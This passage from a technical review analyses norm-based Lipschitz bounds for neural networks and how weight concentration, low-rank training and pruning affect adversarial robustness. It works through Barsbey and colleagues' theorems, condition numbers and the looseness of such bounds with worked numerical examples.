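The left-hand factor depends on k, and equals 1 if k is 1 or the top k singular values are equal. The right-hand factor does not depend on k, so no choice of k can remove the looseness it adds. This factor ranges from 1, when all the singular values are equal, to √h, when only one is nonzero, so it also measures compressibility. It equals 1/(1 − index), where the index is the PQ index with its two settings at 1 and 2, a sparsity score by Diao and colleagues that Barsbey and colleagues discuss.

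A poor choice of k can loosen the bound much more. For a matrix with singular values 10, 2, 1 and 1, the true norm is 10, but the bound is 14.7 with k = 1 and 44.1 with k = 2. Comparing two networks is therefore fair only if k is set by the same rule for both.

### Concentrated rows

For ℓ∞ attacks, Theorem 3.1(a) uses the row totals instead of the singular values:

$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\epsilon_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h k_r}+h\epsilon_r}{k_\nu}\cdot\|W\|_F.$$

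Here $k_\nu$, $\epsilon_\nu$ and $\beta_\nu$ describe the list of row totals. Within each row, $k_r$ entries dominate and $\epsilon_r$ is the remainder, this time measured by Euclidean length. The bound rises when few rows dominate and falls when few entries dominate within each row.

In the earlier example of a 100 by 100 matrix with a Frobenius norm of 10, the ℓ∞ operator norm and the bound are both 10 if every entry is 0.1. If the weight is instead spread evenly over only ten rows, the norm rises to 31.6 and the bound to 100. If each of those ten rows then has only ten nonzero entries, all equal to 1, the norm returns to 10 and the bound falls to 31.6. The bound for singular values has no corresponding term for the sparsity of individual weights. This fits the MNIST experiment, where sparse individual weights offset the harm from concentrated rows but not from concentrated singular values.

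Barsbey and colleagues also examined the connection in reverse, adjusting the entries of random matrices to make one of the two operator norms as large as possible while holding the Frobenius norm fixed. Maximising the ℓ∞ norm concentrated all the weight in a single row, and maximising the spectral norm produced a matrix of rank one. In both cases the other norm also rose, so concentration that harms robustness to one kind of attack is likely to harm robustness to the other.

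### From one layer to the loss

To bound the whole network, Theorem 3.2 multiplies the layer bounds together. For λ hidden layers and Euclidean length it reads

$$L \le \hat L = \prod_{l=1}^{\lambda}\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\|W^l\|_F\;\times\prod_{l=1}^{\lambda-1}A(l).$$

L is the Lipschitz constant of everything before the output layer. The terms A(l) measure interlayer alignment and reduce the bound when the dominant directions of one layer don't feed into those of the next. Any A(l) above 1 can be replaced with 1. The formula uses the same k, ε and β for every layer only to keep the notation short. The ℓ∞ version has the same form, but its alignment correction can apply only to non-overlapping pairs of layers.

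Barsbey and colleagues describe these bounds as tighter than the plain product of norms, which is true only if the alignment terms are small enough to offset the looseness from √h. For two layers like the one in the table at k = 10, the product of the layer bounds is 100 and the product of the true norms is 10, so the alignment term would have to be below 0.1 for the new bound to be tighter.

Corollary 3.3 turns the Lipschitz bound into a limit on the loss, for a classifier with two classes and logistic loss:

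$$\text{adversarial loss} \le \text{clean loss} + \delta\,\hat L\,\|C\|.$$

Here δ is the attack budget and C holds the weights of the output layer. An attack can move the last hidden layer's output by at most $\delta\hat L$. The score can then change by at most ‖C‖ times that amount, which also limits the rise in loss. For ℓ2 attacks, ‖C‖ is the Euclidean length of the output weights, and for ℓ∞ attacks it is the sum of their absolute values.

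Suppose a network has two hidden layers like those in the table and an output layer of length 1, the attack budget is 0.1, and the alignment term is 1. With k = 100, the loss can rise by at most 0.1. With k = 10, the corollary limits the rise to 10, although multiplying the true norms would have given a limit of 1. A classifier that assigns 50% to each class has a logistic loss of 0.69, so a limit of 10 guarantees very little.

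The difference grows quickly with depth. Over ten such layers, reducing k from 100 to 10 multiplies the product of true norms by 100,000 and the product of layer bounds by 10 billion.

### Does a higher bound mean a more fragile network?

A higher upper bound doesn't show that a network has become more vulnerable. If the limit on the rise in loss goes from 0.1 to 10, the actual rise could go from 0.08 to 5, or from 0.08 down to 0.02. A lower bound would be stronger evidence of harm, and Theorem B.4 provides one for a single layer:

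$$\sqrt{\frac{1-h\epsilon^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F \le \|W\|_2.$$

The derivation splits the squared Frobenius norm into contributions from the k dominant singular values and from the rest. The dominant ones contribute at most kσ₁², and the rest contribute at most hε² times the squared Frobenius norm. Rearranging gives the result.

In the table's example, ε is zero and this lower bound equals the true norm in every row. The norm must therefore rise with concentration when the Frobenius norm is fixed and the remainder is negligible. With k = 10 and ε = 0.05, the lower bound is 2.74. At width 100, the bound becomes useless once ε reaches 0.1, and for wider layers the remainder must be even smaller for the bound to be useful.

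The version for concentrated rows is much weaker. When nothing is left over, it reduces to the Frobenius norm divided by the number of dominant rows. For the matrix with ten dense rows, that gives 1, while the true ℓ∞ norm is 31.6.

Even when every layer has a large norm, the network as a whole may not be sensitive. Take the two layers

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

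The weight matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) each have a spectral norm of 10, and one singular value accounts for 99% of each matrix's total. With a ReLU between them, they pass positive inputs through unchanged, so their combined Lipschitz constant is 1, not the 100 given by multiplying their norms. In larger networks, a ReLU may also switch off the neurons that carry an amplified signal, or the output layer may give that signal zero weight. Multiplying lower bounds for the separate layers therefore doesn't give a lower bound for the network.

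Barsbey and colleagues tested whether attacks use the dominant singular directions by training a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons on MNIST. They kept the Frobenius norm fixed and penalised the sum of the singular values, which favours a few large ones. As the penalty increased, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations also aligned more closely with the dominant directions and changed the hidden layer's output by a larger fraction of its original length. These results are better evidence of harm than the rising bound, although they come from a very small network.

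Concentration and scale can also make a network vulnerable to different kinds of attack, although in Theorem 3.1(b), with ε and β fixed, halving k has the same effect as doubling the Frobenius norm. Barsbey and colleagues varied the two separately in fully connected networks and looked for universal adversarial examples, which are single perturbations that work on many inputs. Raising the Frobenius norm made the networks more vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones, while concentrating the weight in a few rows made them more vulnerable to both.

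### Cutting a finished network

So far the Frobenius norm has stayed fixed while the weights became more concentrated. Removing parts of a finished matrix reduces that norm, so it can affect a bound quite differently.

Dropping the smallest singular values doesn't change the spectral norm, because the largest one stays, but the bound by Barsbey and colleagues still rises. If a matrix has 100 singular values of 1 and truncation keeps ten of them, the spectral norm stays at 1, the Frobenius norm falls from 10 to 3.16, and the bound rises from 1 to 3.16. Their formula is therefore a bad guide to what truncation does, and the plain product of spectral norms is better. In general, truncation can never lower their bound as long as k stays the same and the k dominant values are kept.

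Removing whole rows or columns can't increase an operator norm either, a fact that *Optimal and algorithmic norm regularization of random matrices* (2020) uses in its proofs. Pruning neurons without retraining therefore never raises the product-of-norms bound. It may still shrink the margins and make the network easier to fool, as pruning did to the small linear classifier.

Deleting individual weights is less predictable. For example,

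$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{has spectral norm } 1.414,\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\ \text{has } 1.618.$$

In the original matrix, the −1 partly cancels the 1 beside it whenever both inputs have the same sign. Setting the −1 to zero removes that cancellation. Setting an entry to zero can't raise the ℓ∞ operator norm, because that norm adds up absolute values, and it can't raise the Frobenius norm either.

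The effect can be much larger in a big matrix. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) mentions the extreme case of keeping only the positive entries. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of random 1s and −1s, that would raise the spectral norm from about 63 to about 500. The paper describes such a pattern as unlikely with its pruning algorithm. But it does not rely on the spectral norms of pruned matrices, because they can vary so much that bounds based on them would be crude.

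Randomly deleting weights usually shrinks the norm of a random matrix. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that after randomly removing a share $s$ of the weights in a very wide, untrained network, the rest must be multiplied by $(1-s)^{-1/2}$ to compensate. Removing 75% of the weights thus halves the norm, and removing 99% cuts it to a tenth. Pruning the smallest weights shrinks the norm less. For a large matrix of Gaussian random numbers, removing 90% at random leaves about 32% of the spectral norm, while removing the smallest 90% leaves about 66%. Trained matrices are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide for them.

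Guo and colleagues claim that deleting weights lowers a Lipschitz bound. The theorem behind this claim also assumes random deletion, in which each weight is removed independently with a certain probability and the surviving weights keep their values. Barsbey and colleagues instead hold the Frobenius norm fixed while the weights become more concentrated, so the two results don't contradict each other.

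However, the fall that Guo and colleagues guarantee may be tiny. In their proof sketch, it comes from the chance that every neuron in the last hidden layer is inactive, in which case the output does not change with the input. In a wide layer, this is extremely unlikely until pruning has removed nearly all the weights. The theorem is therefore weak support for the idea that moderate pruning makes networks more robust. It also does not cover retraining, which can make the surviving weights larger again.

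### Condition numbers

Doubling every weight in the output layer doubles a network's Lipschitz constant, but also doubles its scores, and without biases in that layer no prediction changes. Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, avoid this problem by comparing relative changes. Their measure of sensitivity for a perturbation a is

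$$\frac{\|f(x+a)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}\bigg/\frac{\|a\|}{\|x\|}.$$

The condition number is the largest ratio of relative change in the output to relative change in the input, for very small perturbations. A ratio of 5 means that a 1% change in the input produces a 5% change in the output. For a matrix and Euclidean length, Savostianova and colleagues take the condition number to be the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. Their Proposition 1 bounds a network's condition number by the product of the condition numbers of its weight matrices and activation functions.

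Savostianova and colleagues trained the small LeNet5 network on MNIST at full rank and with three low-rank methods that removed 80% of the parameters. During training, the condition numbers of the full-rank layers grew moderately, while those of the low-rank layers rose sharply. They suggest that the singular values grow very large to compensate for the missing parameters.

Schotthöfer and colleagues report that the singular values of one VGG16 layer ranged from 0.94 to 1.86 in the ordinary network and from 0.82 to 2.78 in the one trained at low rank, so the condition number rose from 1.97 to 3.38. Most of that increase comes from the larger maximum singular value, which would also raise a Lipschitz bound. The researchers caution that the difference may be smaller in other layers and architectures.

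The theory makes assumptions that compressed networks may not meet. Each activation function must have a finite condition number, as leaky ReLU and the sigmoid do for typical inputs. Plain ReLU isn't among the examples Savostianova and colleagues list. It can output zero for a nonzero input, and any change from zero is infinitely large in relative terms.

Low-rank matrices, the case the theory is meant to explain, have a similar problem. For example, a matrix that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero has 1 as its only nonzero singular value, so its condition number by this definition is also 1. Yet changing the input from (0.01, 1) to (0.02, 1), a change of only 1%, doubles the output. For a low-rank matrix, the bound therefore needs the extra condition that the input lies entirely in the directions the matrix keeps.

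In *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025), Feng and colleagues apply the idea to pruned weights. They accept that heavy pruning can lower an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, but argue that it also tends to raise the condition numbers of the weight matrices, which makes the network more vulnerable. Both effects can occur together, as in the earlier two-by-two example. Deleting the −1 lowers the Frobenius norm from 2 to 1.73, and with it any bound built from Frobenius norms, but raises the spectral norm and increases the condition number from 1 to 2.62.

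Pruning doesn't always raise the condition number. A 2×2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0.5s elsewhere has a condition number of 3, and deleting the 0.5s reduces it to 1. The argument by Feng and colleagues therefore depends on how pruning tends to change real weight matrices.

How one treats zero singular values also matters. The table shows how truncating the smaller singular value affects a two-by-two matrix with singular values 1 and 0.1.

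| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 1 | 1 |
| Theorem 3.1(b) bound, k = 1 | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Condition number, ignoring zeros | 10 | 1 |
| Condition number, counting zeros | 10 | infinite |

The same compression step can make a matrix look better conditioned, worse conditioned or unchanged, depending on how the condition number is defined. Comparing compressed networks by condition number therefore requires knowing which definition was used.

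A low condition number does not guarantee robustness either. Savostianova and colleagues trained two uncompressed LeNet5 networks on MNIST with different methods that both keep every layer's condition number at exactly 1. Under the fast gradient sign method with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, one network's accuracy fell from 98.72% to 94.97% and the other's fell from 96.65% to 62.60%. An ordinary network without this constraint kept 93.28% accuracy under the same attack.

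## How closely does the bound follow the measured gap on the same networks?

Barsbey and colleagues tested their bound on a family of small networks. The bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured rise in loss, but was about ten times too high. This is good evidence that the bound tracks the measured rise, at least for small networks that differ mainly in rank. Few other researchers have computed a bound and run attacks on the same compressed networks, so it is hard to tell how far the result extends.

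### The direct test

Corollary 3.3 bounds the rise in loss for classifiers with two classes, so Barsbey and colleagues split MNIST into digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They built fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 300 neurons, and varied the rank of these layers by factorising the weight matrices. For each network, they compared this bound with the measured rise in loss under attack.

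To compute the bound, Barsbey and colleagues chose k, the number of dominant singular values, and calculated the remainder ε and the spread β from the trained weights. The interlayer alignment term is harder to compute because it depends on which neurons are active. With 300 neurons in the first hidden layer, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many to check for the worst one. They therefore adapted a greedy search from SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's 2018 method for estimating Lipschitz constants. Scaman and Virmaux found that the search came within about 1% of the exact answer on problems small enough to solve exactly. The search can underestimate the maximum but not overestimate it, so the computed bound may be slightly lower than the true one, which matters little when the bound is ten times the measured gap.

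Barsbey and colleagues describe the bound as "an order of magnitude above the empirical loss difference" but still a faithful indicator of robustness. Both can be true because correlation does not depend on scale. Dividing every value of the bound by ten would bring it much closer to the measured gap and leave the correlation at 0.947, but the result would no longer be a guaranteed upper limit.

### What the correlation could mean

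Barsbey and colleagues do not say in their account of the test how many ranks they tried, what the attack budget was, or whether 0.947 is a Pearson or Spearman correlation. All three affect how much the result shows.

A Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. A Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, which is closer to what tracking means. The difference can be extreme, as in these invented numbers:

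| Network | Measured rise in loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 4 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 |
| C | 0.3 | 2 |
| D | 0.4 | 1 |
| E | 2.0 | 20 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.96 and the Spearman correlation is zero. Network E is so much more fragile than the others that it determines the fitted line almost by itself, while the bound ranks the other four in reverse order. The real data may be very different, but the bound could easily produce extreme values. In the earlier example with two hidden layers, reducing k from 100 to 10 multiplied the bound by 100. A few networks of very low rank could therefore largely determine a Pearson correlation.

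The number of networks determines how precise the correlation is. If 0.947 is a Pearson correlation from five networks, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 to almost 1. With twenty networks, it runs from 0.87 to 0.98. (These intervals assume independent, roughly normal data, so they are only a rough guide for networks chosen at successive ranks.)

The attack budget mainly affects how loose the bound is. Barsbey and colleagues' usual ℓ2 budget for networks without adversarial training is 0.125, and they may have used it here. The ratio of bound to gap would change at another budget, even for a linear classifier. In the earlier example, with weights (3, −4) and a clean score of 2, the bound is 8.4 times the actual rise in loss for a tiny budget, 4.3 times at a budget of 0.3, and 1.7 times at a budget of 1. "An order of magnitude" therefore describes the looseness for these networks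 at one budget and is not a general property of the bound.

### Sensitivity around real images

The rise in loss depends on the output layer and the margins as well as on the hidden layers. Barsbey and colleagues also measured something closer to a Lipschitz constant. For 1,000 test images, they calculated

$$\frac{\|\Phi(x+a)-\Phi(x)\|}{\|a\|},$$

where Φ is the network up to its last hidden layer and $a$ is the perturbation found by the attack. If a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the hidden layer's output by 0.5, the ratio is 5.

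No such ratio can exceed the global Lipschitz constant, so the constant lies between the largest of the 1,000 ratios and the norm-based bound. The average ratio is likewise a lower limit on the average local constant. Both lower limits may be well below the true values, because the attack searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, which may not be the one that moves the hidden layer most.

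The largest and the average ratios rose together, and Barsbey and colleagues describe both as closely correlated with the global bound. Typical test images in these networks therefore also became more sensitive as the bound rose, which addresses a common objection that global Lipschitz constants describe a worst case that real inputs may never come near. This correlation is arguably more reassuring than the one with loss, because it compares the bound on the hidden layers with the behaviour of those layers.

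The product of the layers' spectral norms also rose with compressibility, but interlayer alignment showed no consistent pattern. The alignment term allows the new bound to improve on the plain product of norms, but it doesn't explain why the bound rose here. The plain product might have tracked the gap just as well. Barsbey and colleagues do not report the correlation between the two, so the test can't show whether their more elaborate formula ranks networks better.

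Alignment can still affect robustness, even though changing the rank does not change alignment in a predictable direction. In another experiment, Barsbey and colleagues added a training penalty on how well the dominant directions of consecutive layers matched, using an approximation that ignores ReLU. The penalty made compressible networks more robust.

### Rank drives both quantities

Rank was the only thing Barsbey and colleagues deliberately varied in the direct test, and it affects both the bound and the gap. Any other quantity that changes steadily with rank, such as the number of parameters, would also correlate with the gap. An engineer choosing among these networks might do as well by sorting them by rank as by computing the bound.

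The choice of k could strengthen the correlation further. Barsbey and colleagues do not state how they chose it. If they set k equal to the rank, or to a fixed share of it, then the rank they were varying was also in the denominator of the formula. The bound would tend to rise as the rank fell, whatever else training did to the weights.

A harder test would compare networks of equal rank that differ in their random starting weights, penalties or training time. If the bound still predicted which network was more fragile, it would provide information that the rank does not. The networks would also have to vary in width, since a bound that works at 300 neurons can fail across widths.

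The correlation is still informative, because a bound can easily move in the wrong direction under compression, as it did when pruning the small linear classifier lowered the bound but increased the actual rise in loss. Here, the networks trained at lower rank had larger spectral norms, moved further under attack and lost more, as Barsbey and colleagues' theory predicts.

The result is also about loss, and a bound that follows the gap in loss may not follow the gap in accuracy. Suppose an input has a score of 1 and the attack lowers it by 1.5, to −0.5. The logistic loss rises by 0.66. Doubling the output weights changes the two scores to 2 and −1, so the loss rises by 1.19, and the bound on that rise doubles from 1.5 to 3. Both the bound and the rise in loss are larger, but robust accuracy is the same because the attack causes a misclassification in both cases.

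On larger networks, Barsbey and colleagues mostly measured robust accuracy as they increased compressibility. Those experiments test whether vulnerability moves in the predicted direction, but they do not compare the numerical value of the bound in Corollary 3.3 with a measured gap. There is therefore no figure for a ResNet or a transformer comparable to the 0.947.

### Testing separate parts of the theory

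One of the more specific predictions is that sparse individual weights should offset the harm that concentrated rows cause under ℓ∞ attacks, but not the harm that concentrated singular values cause under ℓ2 attacks.

Barsbey and colleagues tested this with an ℓ1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. They trained some networks with this penalty alone, some with a penalty that concentrates the rows or the singular values, and some with both. The results matched the prediction.

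The ℓ1 penalty's effect on the ℓ∞ operator norm explains its benefit better than a general reduction in weight size, which should have helped against both attacks. The ℓ∞ operator norm is the largest row total of absolute weights, and the ℓ1 penalty acts on the sum of all those row totals, so it directly pushes that norm down. The experiment supports using operator norms to explain vulnerability, but one could have predicted the same benefit from the plain ℓ∞ norm, without Theorem 3.1.

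Barsbey and colleagues used universal perturbations, each of which fools a network on many inputs, to test the effects of weight concentration and scale separately. They trained two sets of fully connected networks, based on their CIFAR-10 experiments with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons. In one set, they fixed the Frobenius norm of each layer and increased a penalty that concentrates the weight in a few rows. In the other, they omitted the penalty and fixed the norms at successively larger values. They then computed the perturbations with a version of the fast gradient sign method.

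Only concentrated rows made the networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations, although larger norms also helped ordinary attacks. The same pattern appeared in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 whose norms were fixed at various multiples of their initial values.

This makes sense because larger weights can amplify perturbations in every direction, while the most damaging direction may still differ between images. When a few rows dominate, however, many images share the same weak directions, so one perturbation can work on all of them. Barsbey and colleagues also tested the reverse relationship by training ResNet18 networks against either universal or ordinary perturbations. Training against universal perturbations produced a much smaller spread β among the dominant terms than training against ordinary ones, as one would expect if universal perturbations rely on a few unusually strong directions.

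A network with concentrated weights and one with large weights could have the same bound, yet only the first would be especially vulnerable to universal perturbations. An engineer worried about these perturbations would therefore learn more from the separate terms for concentration and scale than from their product.

Theorem 3.2 covers only the layers before the output. If those layers cause the vulnerability, replacing the output layer should not remove it. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-100 with increasing row concentration, froze everything before the output, and trained a new output layer for CIFAR-10. The more compressible networks were again less robust.

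Another experiment increased compressibility by raising the initial learning rate instead of using a penalty. At first this made the network more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, but the benefit quickly disappeared once the higher learning rate began to make the rows more compressible. Because the direct test changed rank instead, this result helps show that the effect isn't specific to factorised layers. But the learning rate changes many things about a network, and the result again shows only the direction of the effect.

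Finally, Barsbey and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ operator norms of ResNet18 networks pruned with HARP and with grouped kernel pruning, which rearranges and removes parts of filters. Both methods are designed to preserve robustness, and both controlled the norms better than their baselines did, although neither does so explicitly. The comparison for grouped kernel pruning is more convincing because that method involves no adversarial training, which could itself have reduced the norms. Still, comparing each method with a baseline can't show how closely norms follow robustness as pruning increases.

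### Other comparisons

At any level of sparsity, the Lipschitz bound for a linear classifier with two classes equals the length of the perturbation the attack finds, so the looseness is 1. Guo and colleagues studied such classifiers on MNIST, including one that separates 1s from 7s. They note that the length of DeepFool's perturbation equals the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. Hidden layers break this equality, so the result doesn't show how well a bound works on a deep network.

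In *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks*, Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues (2022) pruned ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with eight methods and averaged the results over three training runs. Almost all the methods made the networks more robust to a one-step ℓ∞ attack, but not to a one-step ℓ2 attack. To track both results, an ℓ∞ bound would have to fall with pruning while an ℓ2 bound did not.

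However, the attack was weak, so the improvement under ℓ∞ may not be real. The dense network kept 19.9% accuracy under a one-step attack, while stronger attacks at standard budgets typically reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to almost zero. Pruning may have made the gradients less useful to a one-step attack without making the network much harder to fool.

The ℓ2 results are also hard to interpret because Ayle and colleagues give the budget as 8 for both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. If both figures refer to pixel values from 0 to 255, the ℓ∞ budget is the standard 8/255, but the ℓ2 budget is only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixteenth of the usual 0.5. An ℓ∞ perturbation that used its full budget would be 55 times longer in ℓ2 norm, so the two attacks would differ greatly in strength as well as in norm.

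*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) also compares a Lipschitz calculation with observed results at different pruning levels, but it treats pruning itself as the perturbation. It examines backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network and that compression can activate. For one input to a ResNet18, the study compares the margin with the product of √2, the estimated Lipschitz constant and the size of the weight change. By this calculation, pruning less than 11% of the weights could not activate the backdoor for that input. The backdoor succeeded more than 70% of the time only once sparsity reached about 20%.

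Those two thresholds are fairly close for a worst-case calculation. However, one applies to a single input and the other describes a success rate over many inputs, so their ratio doesn't measure how loose the bound is. The guarantee also holds only if the Lipschitz estimate is high enough. The result suggests that such a calculation can be useful for weight changes, but it doesn't show how closely a bound follows vulnerability to input changes.

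The work on condition numbers provides the kinds of measurements needed for a second direct test, but too few of them. Schotthöfer and colleagues connect the higher condition number of one layer in a low-rank VGG16 with the network's lower accuracy under attack. They compare only two networks, and the chosen layer may not represent the rest. In another layer of a VGG16 trained at low rank, the condition number exceeded 1,000 after a few training steps, compared with 3.38 in the chosen layer. The bound multiplies the condition numbers of all the layers, so a single layer gives little idea of its value. Savostianova and colleagues report robust accuracy at two compression ratios, 0.5 and 0.8, which is also too few to establish how closely their bound follows the measurements.

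More comparisons would be useful because different norm-based arguments predict opposite effects of compression. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, for example, uses a product of weight norms to argue that sparser networks should be more robust. The correlation of 0.947 supports Barsbey and colleagues' bound on networks of varying rank, but it isn't evidence for a bound that falls as pruning removes individual weights.

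## Why are norm-based bounds so much looser than attack results?

Norm-based bounds are loose mainly because they multiply worst cases that can't all happen at once. One layer may strongly stretch a direction that the previous layer barely produces, and neurons that would amplify a perturbation together may never be active together. The bounds also cover inputs far from any real image. An attack that fails to find the worst perturbation widens the gap further because it underestimates the network's vulnerability. Tighter methods remove much of this looseness in small networks, but they take longer to run, and none gives the exact answer for a large network.

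### Layers that do not line up

Two layers with large norms may not amplify any change to the input when combined, as in the earlier pair of diagonal matrices. In a milder case, the weight matrices are diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10). The product of their spectral norms is 100, but each layer stretches a different coordinate, so no change to the input grows by more than a factor of 10. The bound is therefore ten times too high.

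Correcting for this requires knowing more about each matrix than its largest singular value. Each singular value has an input direction and an output direction, and the matrix maps a vector along the input direction to one along the output direction, scaled by the singular value. Let u be the output direction of the first layer's largest singular value, and v the input direction of the second layer's largest. The two singular values multiply in full if u and v are parallel, but if u and v are perpendicular, the second layer's largest singular value does not act on the signal that the first layer amplifies most.

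ReLU complicates this, because it can switch off some coordinates of u on the way. The relevant measure of alignment is therefore

$$m = \max_{t}\left|\,t_1u_1v_1 + t_2u_2v_2 + \cdots + t_nu_nv_n\right|,$$

where each t lies between 0 (neuron off) and 1 (neuron on). SeqLip, the method by Scaman and Virmaux whose search Barsbey and colleagues adapted, multiplies the plain product by one correction for each pair of neighbouring layers. Luo and colleagues give the correction as

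$$\sqrt{(1-r-r')\,m^2 + r + r' + rr'},$$

where r and r′ are the second-largest singular value divided by the largest, in the first and second layer. For the two diagonal matrices, m is 0 and both ratios are 0.1. The correction is 0.46, and the bound falls from 100 to 46. It is still 4.6 times too high because the formula makes a generous allowance for the smaller singular values.

ReLU can make the alignment worse than in a linear network. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular because the positive and negative terms in the sum above nearly cancel. But if only the neurons with positive terms are active, nothing cancels. The absolute values of all the terms add up to about 2/π, and the positive terms make up roughly half of that, so m is about 1/π, or 0.32.

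If the layers' singular vectors are independent and one singular value dominates every layer, the bound shrinks by a factor of about π for each pair of adjacent layers. For AlexNet, which has eight weight layers, that would reduce the product from 790,000 to about 260. This is only an illustration because, as Luo and colleagues point out, the singular vectors of trained layers are not independent.

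The correction also depends on how dominant the largest singular value is. With m at 0.32 and the same ratio of second to largest singular value in both layers, the formula improves on the plain product only if that ratio is below about 41%. A layer with several equally large singular values gets no correction. Concentrating a layer's weight in a single direction therefore tends to raise its norm, but also lets an alignment term correct more. The alignment terms in Barsbey and colleagues' bound work on the same principle, but they must also offset the √h step, which loosens that bound as layers become more compressible.

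### Neurons that are never active together

A network with two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value of a number:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The two-neuron network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, whose slope is never steeper than 1. Each of its two weight matrices has a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2. The ℓ∞ operator norms are 1 and 2, which also give a bound of 2. Both bounds are loose because only one of the neurons is active at a time, and if both were, their contributions to the slope would cancel.

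Stacking layers compounds the error. Applying the absolute value ten times gives the same function as applying it once, so its Lipschitz constant is still 1, but the norm-based bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Choosing better weights can't solve the problem. Huster and colleagues proved this for ℓ∞ by adding the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope to the size of its slope at each end. They showed that this total is at most twice the product of norms. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at both ends, so the total is 4 and the product must be at least 2. A zigzag with nine corners, whose slope alternates between 1 and −1, has a total of 20, so its product must be at least 10. A sine wave is also never steeper than 1, but its slope never stops changing, so no finite product is enough to approximate it arbitrarily well along the whole line.

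We get a tighter bound by treating the two layers together. We multiply the weights that remain under each on-off pattern of the hidden neurons, then take the largest norm across all patterns. In the network for |x|, the four patterns give slopes of 0, 1, −1 and 0, so the bound is 1, which is exact.

But some activation patterns never occur. Changing one sign gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1. The paired bound is 2, because the slope would be 2 if both neurons were on, although no input can switch both on. Huster and colleagues construct another function with the same problem. They conclude that paired bounds are tighter than plain products but can still become arbitrarily loose for functions that oscillate.

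### Inputs far from the data

Even the exact global constant can greatly overstate how sensitive a network is on real inputs. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the network computes

$$f(x) = 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5).$$

The network's slope is 0.1 for every possible pixel value and 10.1 when x exceeds 5, which is outside the pixel range. The global Lipschitz constant is therefore 10.1, or 101 times the slope that an attacker can exploit. The product of spectral norms is 14.1, or 141 times that slope.

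If the second neuron switched on at 0 instead of 5, the network would be 101 times more sensitive on real inputs, but the bound would stay the same because biases cancel out of its derivation.

A local constant avoids this, but it has to hold across the whole perturbation budget. The change in a score is the sum of many small changes along the path from the clean input to the attacked one, so the steepest gradient anywhere within the budget limits how much an attack can change the score. The gradient at the clean input may be much smaller if the function bends sharply nearby. This is one way gradient masking arises, and so a small gradient at an image does not guarantee small gradients around it.

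### Converting between norms

Spectral norms bound the effect of a perturbation in terms of its ℓ2 length, but many attacks limit its ℓ∞ size instead. If an attacker can change each of d inputs by up to ε, the perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of ε√d. An ℓ2 Lipschitz bound must therefore be multiplied by √d to be valid for ℓ∞. This factor is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

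How much this conversion loosens the bound depends on the weights. For a linear score, the exact limit is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, while the converted limit is ε√d times their Euclidean length. The two are equal if all the weights have the same magnitude. If only k of the d weights are nonzero, and those k have equal magnitude, the converted limit is √(d/k) times the exact one. This ratio is about 3.2 if 90% of the weights are removed and 10 if 99% are removed. Pruning can therefore loosen a converted bound even in a linear classifier, where the ℓ∞ operator norm would have been exact.

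### Sensitive directions that leave the answer unchanged

A perturbation can move a network's scores a long way without changing which score is highest. For example, suppose the scores for two classes are

$$f_1 = 10x_1 + 0.5x_2, \qquad f_2 = 10x_1 - 0.5x_2.$$

The spectral norm is 14.1, almost entirely because of x₁. But changing x₁ moves both scores equally, so it never changes the prediction. The difference between the scores is x₂, so an input with a margin of 1 is at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary. The usual formula, margin/(√2 L), certifies a radius of only 0.05.

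Bounding the difference between each pair of scores directly gives an exact bound in this example. In a deeper network, the hidden layers may still amplify directions that cancel when the scores are subtracted, and a product of the layers' norms includes that amplification in full. A bound on the rise in loss is even looser, as it was for the small linear classifier.

### Attacks that miss the worst case

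Suppose a bound allows the loss to rise by 5, the worst real perturbation raises it by 0.5, and an attack finds a rise of 0.4. The bound is 10 times too high but appears to be 12.5 times too high because the attack missed the worst perturbation. A strong attack usually misses little of the rise, as the tightly clustered results of Mądry and colleagues' 100,000 restarts suggest. A missed perturbation could not plausibly explain a bound that is thousands of times too high.

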